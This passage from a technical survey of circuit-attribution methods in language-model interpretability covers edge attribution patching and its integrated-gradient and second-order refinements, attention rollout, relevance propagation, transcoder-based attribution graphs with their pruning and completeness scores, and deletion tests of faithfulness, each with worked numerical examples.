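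In the example with A and B, every step is linear, so EAP gives exactly the scores that patching does. It is less accurate in real models. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's scores and the results of patching (R² = 0.27). Judging by the fitted line, EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. It still recovered known circuits about as well as ACDC, because selecting edges only requires the important ones to rank near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

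EAP also can't use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models as its loss. EAP takes its gradient at the clean prompt, where the two models are identical and the divergence is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

### Saturation and averaged gradients

The same problem can affect a single edge, even with a suitable loss. For example, if f(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 3 on the clean prompt and x = 0 on the corrupted one, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But f is saturated at x = 3, meaning that small changes in x don't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0.

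Averaging the gradient over the whole interval from 0 to 3 solves the problem here. The gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1. Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input words or pixels, is based on this idea.

Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the two prompts by mixing their token embeddings, e for the clean prompt and e′ for the corrupted one, and take the gradient at m points along the way:

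EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1, …, m

They use five steps, which take five backward passes and six forward passes because the last step is the clean prompt. The KL divergence also works as a loss because most of the points lie away from the clean prompt.

Five steps give only a rough average. With f(x) = min(x, 1), the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of the formula that includes the corrupted end of the path instead of the clean end, which would give 1.2. Both estimates approach 1 as the number of steps grows.

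However, adding steps does not make EAP-IG exact for edges inside a model. Patching an edge changes one term and leaves the rest of the clean run alone, while blending the prompts changes every activation. EAP-IG therefore averages gradients from states that patching the edge would never produce. A similar method by Marks and colleagues blends the outputs of components. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their EAP-IG but ran slower, because it needs more computation as the model gets deeper.

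### Repairing the linear estimate

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that patching shows to be important but attribution patching misses. They scored components instead of edges, using the gradient at each component's own output. They found two common causes of these misses.

One case where the linear estimate fails is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and one has an attention score 8 points higher than the other. The softmax gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.9997. If corrupting the query reduces the lead to zero, the weight falls by about 0.5, to 0.5, but the gradient at the clean prompt predicts a change of only 0.003. AtP*, the improved method, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for what comes after them. For all queries and keys together, this adds less compute than two forward passes.

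The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. If the indirect effect is misestimated by 10%, as −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1 and the component drops far down the ranking. AtP* recomputes the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, then averages their absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect prevents the two effects from cancelling. This requires one additional backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues still treat the result as a shortlist and advise patching the highest-ranked components to check them.

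Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that repairs at the component itself miss the main source of error. If patching changes an activation by δ, and g and H are the first and second derivatives of the metric, then

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Attribution patching uses only the first term. The second term measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang found that this change depends mostly on the network after the component. In their tests, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

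They calculate the second term with one more backward pass. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 helps identify the repeated name in the indirect-object task. It ranks 7th by patching but only 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it up to 12th. On the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduces the average error on the five most important components from 19.8% to 8.4% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduces the error to 3.5%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients, calculated separately for each head, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of this size, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the single-step correction.

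The correction assumes that the metric changes smoothly and that δ is not too large. In Pythia-410M, where the changes were large, a single step increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%. A single step wouldn't help with f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 3 either, because the second derivative there is also zero.

### Attention rollout and information flow routes

All methods that patch edges or estimate the effect of patching require a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one token for token. Most sentences that people write have no obvious corrupted version. Another group of methods needs only the original prompt and divides credit for the model's behavior on that prompt among its components.

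Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, is the simplest of these methods. For each layer, it averages the attention patterns of all heads, then mixes that average in equal parts with the token's own position to represent the residual stream. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives each input token's share of the final position. Suppose a two-token prompt goes through two layers and, after this mixing, the second position takes 0.3 from the first position in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2. The first token's share is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, and the second token gets the remaining 0.63.

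Rollout requires one forward pass and some matrix multiplication. It ignores the vectors that the heads move and the MLPs' computations. It also ignores the answer being explained, so a prompt gets the same rollout whether the researcher asks why the model favoured "Mary" or why it didn't favour "John". Later methods apply the same multiplication to better scores. For example, *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) rolls out attention weighted by relevance.

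Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the vectors themselves. The nodes in their graph are the states of the residual stream at each token after each block, and the edges are the vectors that heads, MLPs and the stream add together to make the next state. If a state y is the sum of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, each vector's importance is proportional to

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

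where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), the sum is (3, 1). The proximities are 3 and 1, so the vectors get 75% and 25% of the credit. The algorithm begins at the last state, keeps the edges above a threshold, and repeats the process for each state they come from. It treats attention weights as constants and needs one forward pass. On 50 indirect-object examples it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

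The measure gives no credit to a vector that cancels another. If z₂ is (−1, 0) instead, the sum is (2, 0) and z₂ has a proximity of 0, even though it cancels a third of z₁. Heads that erase earlier outputs, like those Janiak and colleagues found, could therefore be missing from the graph. Because the search starts from the whole final state, a long vector can also get a large share of the credit without affecting the answer's logit.

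Ferrando and Voita's routes for the indirect-object task include most of the heads that earlier researchers found by patching, along with several that are active on almost any text. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied both methods to multilingual models, also reports that flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components. Patching excludes these components because they behave the same way on both of the prompts it compares. Whether they should be excluded depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the whole prediction or only what separates it from an alternative.

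Ferrando and Voita also think that patching depends too much on the choice of alternative. In the task with years, the earlier researchers had corrupted the prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01". The model still has to compare numbers on these prompts, because a war that began in 1701 can't have ended in 1700. The heads that compare numbers remained important on the "01" prompts but became less so when Ferrando and Voita used "00".

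### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the logit and passes it backwards. Researchers developed it to find which pixels an image classifier relied on, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score the heads of a transformer. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer:

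Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l − 1) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l) = logit

In a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If a unit's value of 5 is the sum of contributions of 8 and −3, and its relevance is 10, the inputs receive 16 and −6. In the earlier example, LRP starts with B's contribution of 3 and A's direct contribution of −1. It then passes B's 3 back to A, giving A a total of 2. Because every step in this example is linear, gradient times activation gives the same scores.

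Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, where there is no single correct way to divide the relevance. Most versions of LRP make these steps linear by treating part of the calculation as constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list common rules:

| Step | What the rule treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale that divides the vector |
| Attention | The attention weights |
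| GELU or SiLU activation | The factor that multiplies the input |
| Product of two signals (gate) | Half of the product, so that the total relevance doesn't double |
| Linear layer | Nothing |

Holding the attention weights constant leaves the queries and keys without relevance. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also sends relevance back through the attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), earlier versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside attention blocks and didn't redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

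LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to forecasting models by multiplying each input by a gradient from one backward pass with modified rules. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the graph of operations that machine-learning software already records to compute gradients, so researchers don't have to rewrite it for each type of model.

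As with direct logit attribution, the scores can add up to the logit without being faithful. Their faithfulness depends on how the rules divide the relevance, which they do for the original prompt without testing what would happen on another prompt.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reintroduced this second prompt in relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that LRP assigns to the component. Like attribution patching, RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, it raised the correlation with actual patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

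The saturation example suggests why. An LRP rule like the one used for GELU would write min(x, 1) as x times a factor, which is 1/3 at x = 3, and hold that factor constant. If the corrupted value is 0, the estimated effect is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. If the corrupted value is 2, the output stays at 1, so the true effect is 0. The ordinary gradient correctly gives 0, but the rule gives (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3. RelP can therefore recover effects that attribution patching misses, but it can also give nonzero estimates where there is no effect.

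### Methods in use in 2026

EAP-IG has become the usual choice for finding circuits quickly. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of it had the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for these methods. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find the part of a model to change when editing its knowledge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares its own method with EAP, EAP-IG and a version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence.

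ACDC also remains in use despite the computation it requires. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it repeatedly on five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes it among its stable methods, along with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, another gradient method. The toolkit also offers contextual decomposition, which needs no gradients. It splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through the model. The developers chose methods that work differently so that users can check one method's circuit against another's.

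A circuit of heads and MLPs doesn't show what information its edges carry. Two tasks can use the same edge between two MLPs for unrelated information, and the component graph would look the same for both. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work, which can't detect differences between features inside a component.

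## Methods that trace credit through learned features

Researchers can also build the graph out of learned features instead of heads and MLPs. Features often have readable meanings, so the edges between them suggest what information passes from one part of the model to another. An edge might run from a feature for the word "Digital" to one that promotes answers starting with D. To calculate these edges exactly, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and rewrite the model's computation on one prompt so that every step between features is linear. The edges are exact for the rewritten model, which may work differently from the original.

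### Moving the nonlinearity into the nodes

When a sparse autoencoder feature before an MLP affects another after it, the effect passes through the MLP's neurons, often thousands of them, each with its own nonlinear step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this limits what patching on one sentence can show, because the neurons respond differently to each input. Patching may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether it would do so in another sentence or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

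A per-layer transcoder, or PLT, replaces a single MLP with a wider network in which few units are active at a time. For the MLP's input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which inputs turn it on. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction it writes to in the residual stream. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ‖z‖₁. This is the same loss as for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the MLP's output.

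The transcoder is also nonlinear because it contains a ReLU, but the nonlinear step now happens inside the nodes of the graph instead of between them. An edge runs from the source feature's activation, after its ReLU, to the target feature's pre-activation, which is the input to the target's ReLU. Only the residual stream and the attention blocks lie between these two points, and both are linear once the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales. Edges between ordinary neurons would be linear for the same reason, but far more neurons than features are active at once, and neurons are harder to interpret.

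A linear edge shows how much a source adds to a feature's pre-activation, which is not always how much the feature's activation would fall without that source. Suppose a feature has a bias of −1 and receives 1 from each of two sources, so its pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Removing either source turns the feature off and lowers its activation by 1. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, although together they contribute 2.

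### Edges between per-layer transcoder features

For two features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues calculate the edge as

edge(i → j) = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the source's activation, dᵢ its decoder vector and eⱼ the target's encoder vector. If the source has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the edge is 2. On another prompt, where the activation is 10, the edge is 5. The dot product stays at 0.5 because it depends only on the transcoders' weights. It is a virtual weight like the ones that Elhage and colleagues defined between components, but here it connects two features.

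Credit can also come from another position, through an attention head. If the head gives position s a weight of α, that position contributes

α × (W_OVᵀ eⱼ) · x_s

where x_s is the residual stream that the head reads at position s and W_OV is the head's OV circuit written as one matrix. Since x_s is itself a sum of earlier outputs, the researcher can divide this contribution among the features that produced it. Dunefsky and colleagues start from one target feature, keep its largest sources, and repeat the process for each of those until they have a set of paths running back towards the input.

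Researchers can also use the virtual weights to study a feature without running the model on any text. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

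Many virtual weights never matter in practice. Ameisen and colleagues found many unrelated features among the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together removes many of these connections, but it can also remove real ones, because a feature that always suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it. Graphs for a single prompt avoid the problem by including only features active on that prompt.

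Sparsity would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to interpret than those of a sparse autoencoder, so Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on Pythia-410M, an open model. They examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, independently combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders to make the paths through MLPs and OV circuits linear.

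### Cross-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders tend to learn the same feature in successive layers. One likely reason is that, in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. Each layer divides the stream by its scale before reading it, so the contribution of earlier layers shrinks unless later layers write the same information again. Per-layer transcoders represent each repetition as a separate feature, so a graph built from them contains long chains of near-duplicates.

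A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, can represent the whole chain as one feature. The feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

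JumpReLU returns its input unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is a sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3.

Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together. If y^ℓ is the MLP's real output, they minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · aᵢ^ℓ)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, where W_dec,i^ℓ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i into one and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty acts roughly like a count of active features. Including the length of the decoder vectors stops the transcoder from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors.

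The extra decoders take a lot of compute to train. In a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, it would take 3,844 hours.

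They trained CLTs for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Haiku's CLT therefore reconstructed the MLPs' output less accurately, even though it used more features.

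### An exact copy for a single prompt

The simplest way to use a CLT is to build a replacement model, which is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Its attention blocks work as usual, but they and all later features receive slightly wrong inputs, so errors can build up from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial predictions, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

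A copy that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. They calculate which transcoder features are active and what those features predict for each MLP output.
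3. They subtract each prediction from the real output and add the difference back as a constant, separately for each layer and token position.
4. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the recorded values.

For instance, if an MLP writes 10 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 8, the constant adds the missing 2. The local replacement model then matches the original model's internal values and output exactly.

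The match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would produce a perfect match, because the constants would supply every MLP's whole output. The important quantity is the share of the computation that runs through features rather than constants.

### Building the attribution graph

The attribution graph shows the direct effects between parts of the local replacement model. It has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error constants and the possible next tokens. An open implementation of the method, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

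A feature can receive edges from tokens, earlier features and error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't show where the missing output came from. Tracing therefore stops at error nodes.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

The sum covers every layer ℓ that s writes to before t reads the stream. a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J^ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that maps a vector from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. With per-layer transcoders, the source writes to only one layer. If both features are also at the same position and no attention head connects them, the formula reduces to Dunefsky and colleagues' product of an activation and a dot product.

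The software computes the Jacobian while treating attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP outputs as constants. The remaining computation is linear, so the derivative gives the exact effect. The Jacobian is a sum over all routes that use only the residual stream and attention heads. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Routes through later MLPs don't count towards this edge because they pass through other features, which have their own edges.

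Suppose the source has an activation of 5 at an earlier token, and two heads carry its output to the target's position. The first head has an attention weight of 0.4, and its OV matrix maps the source's decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder is 1.5. For the second, the attention weight is 0.1 and the dot product is −1. The edge is then 5 × (0.4 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1) = 2.5. The graph shows only this total, so a reader can't see which heads carried the information.

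Adding up a feature's incoming edges gives its pre-activation:

h_t = Σ_s A(s → t)

Some transcoders also have a bias, which the researcher adds as a constant. If h_t is above the threshold, JumpReLU passes it on unchanged, so the edges account for the feature's full activation. The edges into each logit likewise account for its full value. Edge attribution patching, by contrast, gives scores that need not sum to any particular total, although it measures them on the real model.

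One backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources, so the total compute grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can start at the output and trace back only from the nodes that seem most important so far. Unlike most edge-patching methods, building the graph doesn't require a corrupted prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate a graph with an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the words' first letters, which lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has little influence, and the researchers suspect it matters mainly by changing where the heads attend.

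The researchers simplified this graph by hand, grouping related features into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but they all feed the same later features on this prompt, so they are grouped into one supernode. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for all the cases they wanted to show. The simplified diagrams therefore depend on human judgement as well as on the edge weights.

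### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output through all paths. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming weights by their sum. In the resulting matrix A, the entry in row t and column s is the share of t's input that comes from s.

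Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive in two steps, and higher powers give those that arrive in three or more. The indirect influence matrix adds them all up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the logit's row of B. If the graph contains several logits, the researchers average their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

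A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it. At each node, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share. The walk ends when it reaches a token or an error node.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect. In the example with A and B, now treated as features, A contributes 3 to B's pre-activation and −1 directly to the answer's logit, and B contributes 3 to the logit. The logit's inputs have absolute values of 3 and 1, so B's share is 0.75 and A's direct share is 0.25. All of B's input comes from A, so A's influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

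If A's direct contribution were −3, it would cancel B's contribution, and removing A would leave the logit unchanged. A's influence would still be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Influence measures how much passes through a node, including contributions that oppose the answer or cancel each other, so it doesn't predict how far the logit would fall without the node. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but that would ignore the opposing route and also give A an influence of 1.

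To prune the graph, they rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. They then recalculate influence and score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by its target's influence. The top edges that together account for about 98% of the total stay in the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and for one acronym prompt they report what happens at other node thresholds:

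| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from parts of the graph the reader can see. At the default setting, the graph is small enough to read, but 30% of that input comes from error nodes or pruned nodes.

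### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* defines both precisely and uses them to evaluate graphs of whole conversations. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from tokens to the logit entirely through features. The completeness score takes the fraction of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, then averages these fractions, weighted by each node's influence on the logit.

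Suppose the logit in a small graph receives 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature receives 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from another error node. The only path from the token to the logit has strength 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The error nodes account for the remaining 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the replacement score is 0.4.

For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the logit. Their non-error fractions are 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is

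(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

Completeness is higher because a partly explained path still adds to it. The logit's input from the feature counts in full, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained. A path that begins at an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, however many features it passes through afterwards.

The replacement score is the probability that the random walk ends at a token, so it falls as paths get longer. Suppose every node takes 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. Completeness is then 0.8 for any path length, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for paths of two steps and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for paths of four.

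Both scores measure coverage. A feature counts as explained even if nobody can interpret it, and neither score reflects why attention heads attended where they did. A graph could score 1 on both and still describe steps that the original model doesn't perform.

Different tools can also calculate these scores differently. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the versions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, count only the features a user has grouped in a subgraph. In the small graph above, leaving the one feature out of the subgraph would lower the replacement score from 0.4 to 0, even though the transcoder hasn't changed.

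### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on 18L, with 10 million total features each. They give scores for two example prompts. The model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone" and the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark".

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | "telephone" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
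| Completeness score | "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | "Denmark" | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two graphs lose about the same share of influence to errors at each step. The large gap in replacement on the "telephone" prompt comes mostly from the CLT's shorter paths, and much less from its features capturing more of each node's input. From the definitions, the average number of steps in the random walk is the share of influence that ends in errors divided by the share lost at each step, which gives 0.39 / 0.20 ≈ 2.0 steps for the CLT and 0.63 / 0.22 ≈ 2.9 for the PLTs.

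For the Copenhagen prompt, the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph shortens this path to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break the path. But if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the CLT graph leaves out steps that the model takes. So neither a short path nor the higher replacement score that comes with it is evidence of faithfulness.

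The examples agree with averages over a larger set of 260 prompts taken from short passages of ordinary training text. On these prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders raised the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than a baseline that used the model's own neurons and set weak activations to zero.

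Comparing the two designs with equal numbers of features favours the CLT, since each of its features has more decoder vectors and takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal training compute. The CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer features to reach the same performance. In perturbation tests, the two designs were about equally faithful to the original model.

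### Open tools and what they achieve

Most researchers can't train transcoders for every layer of a large model, so they depend on those that others have released. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues tested their library on models with up to 14 billion parameters and connected it to Neuronpedia, where users can create graphs without writing code. They agree that CLTs give sparser circuits but are harder to train. With the library, they released per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but CLTs only for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion.

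The package page for *circuit-tracer* now also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. Tracing most of the larger open models therefore still requires per-layer transcoders, which produce longer paths. By default, the library prunes at the same thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and includes at most 7,500 feature nodes.

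Training a CLT has become easier. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 300 million tokens of text, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. It has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about a million in total. Storage was also a problem, because training needs the model's activations at every layer. These took up about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to around 4.

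Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and this Llama model. Both are higher than 18L's scores on the "telephone" prompt, but the models, prompts and transcoders all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer CLTs are better. The CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. The remaining 20% to 30% enters the graph through error nodes.

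Draye and colleagues also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Researchers therefore minimise the reconstruction error and hope that the replacement score improves too. However, a lower reconstruction error doesn't always come with a higher replacement score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoder features with "nested" ones, which the researchers trained to describe whole turns of a conversation as well as single tokens. On 300 conversations, the nested features gave better graph scores than ordinary features averaged over each turn, even though their reconstruction error on single tokens was slightly higher (0.167 versus 0.162).

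Newer tools are also meant to fill the gap left by frozen attention. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from OpenMOSS, the group behind Ge and colleagues' work. These graphs include sparse replacements for attention layers and trace the QK circuits. Attention is harder to trace than the MLPs because the score between two positions depends on a product of query and key. Credit for the score therefore goes to pairs of features, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

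## Evidence from deleting inputs and cutting out parts of the model

If an attribution correctly identifies the parts that matter, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. Most tests of faithfulness rely on one of these two predictions. Researchers can run these tests on any model without knowing how it works, but the results also depend on how they remove a part and what they put in its place.

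### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Researchers test the scores for a prompt's tokens by removing the highest-scoring tokens a few at a time and recording the probability of the original answer after each step. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. Deleting tokens in method X's order lowers this to 0.50, 0.20 and then 0.10, while method Y's order lowers it to 0.85, 0.60 and then 0.10. The average after deletion is 0.27 for X and 0.52 for Y, so X is better at finding the tokens that the answer depends on.

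The test works poorly when a prompt repeats information. If the prompt states a fact twice, deleting either mention barely lowers the probability, so a method that correctly credits both looks wrong unless both are deleted. Deletion also leaves broken sentences, unlike most of the model's training text, and the probability may fall because the text is odd. Comparing the result with random deletions only partly corrects for this, because removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing "the". Methods that calculate their scores by deleting words also have an advantage over attention and gradients, because the test repeats their procedure.

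Long answers cause another problem because a model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that many existing methods score each generated token against the prompt and then add up the scores. If the model works out an intermediate result and uses it later, the prompt tokens that led to that result may get little credit for the final answer.

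Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, uses a graph whose nodes are the tokens (or sentences, to save computation) of the prompt and the answer. The edges come from an existing attribution method, which can be based on attention, gradients or changes to the input. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores into each generated token add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled scores, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹, which sums over all paths through the graph. Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum to prune attribution graphs.

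For example, suppose a model reads two prompt tokens, p and q, writes r, and then writes its answer. The token r takes 0.9 from p and 0.1 from q. The answer takes 0.2 from p, 0.2 from q and 0.6 from r. The direct scores for p and q are both 0.2. Tracing back through r raises p's share to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 and q's to 0.26.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five existing methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models. They used three datasets that require several steps of retrieval or reasoning, and measured both faithfulness and how well the explanations covered the text known to be relevant. CAGE's average improvement was up to 40%, and its largest was 134%. Direct scores can evidently miss a lot when a model reasons in writing. But CAGE's edges connect words, not layers, so the result is not evidence that tracing credit through a model's layers is more faithful. Walker and Ewetz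 describe the graph as an abstraction for following influence, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

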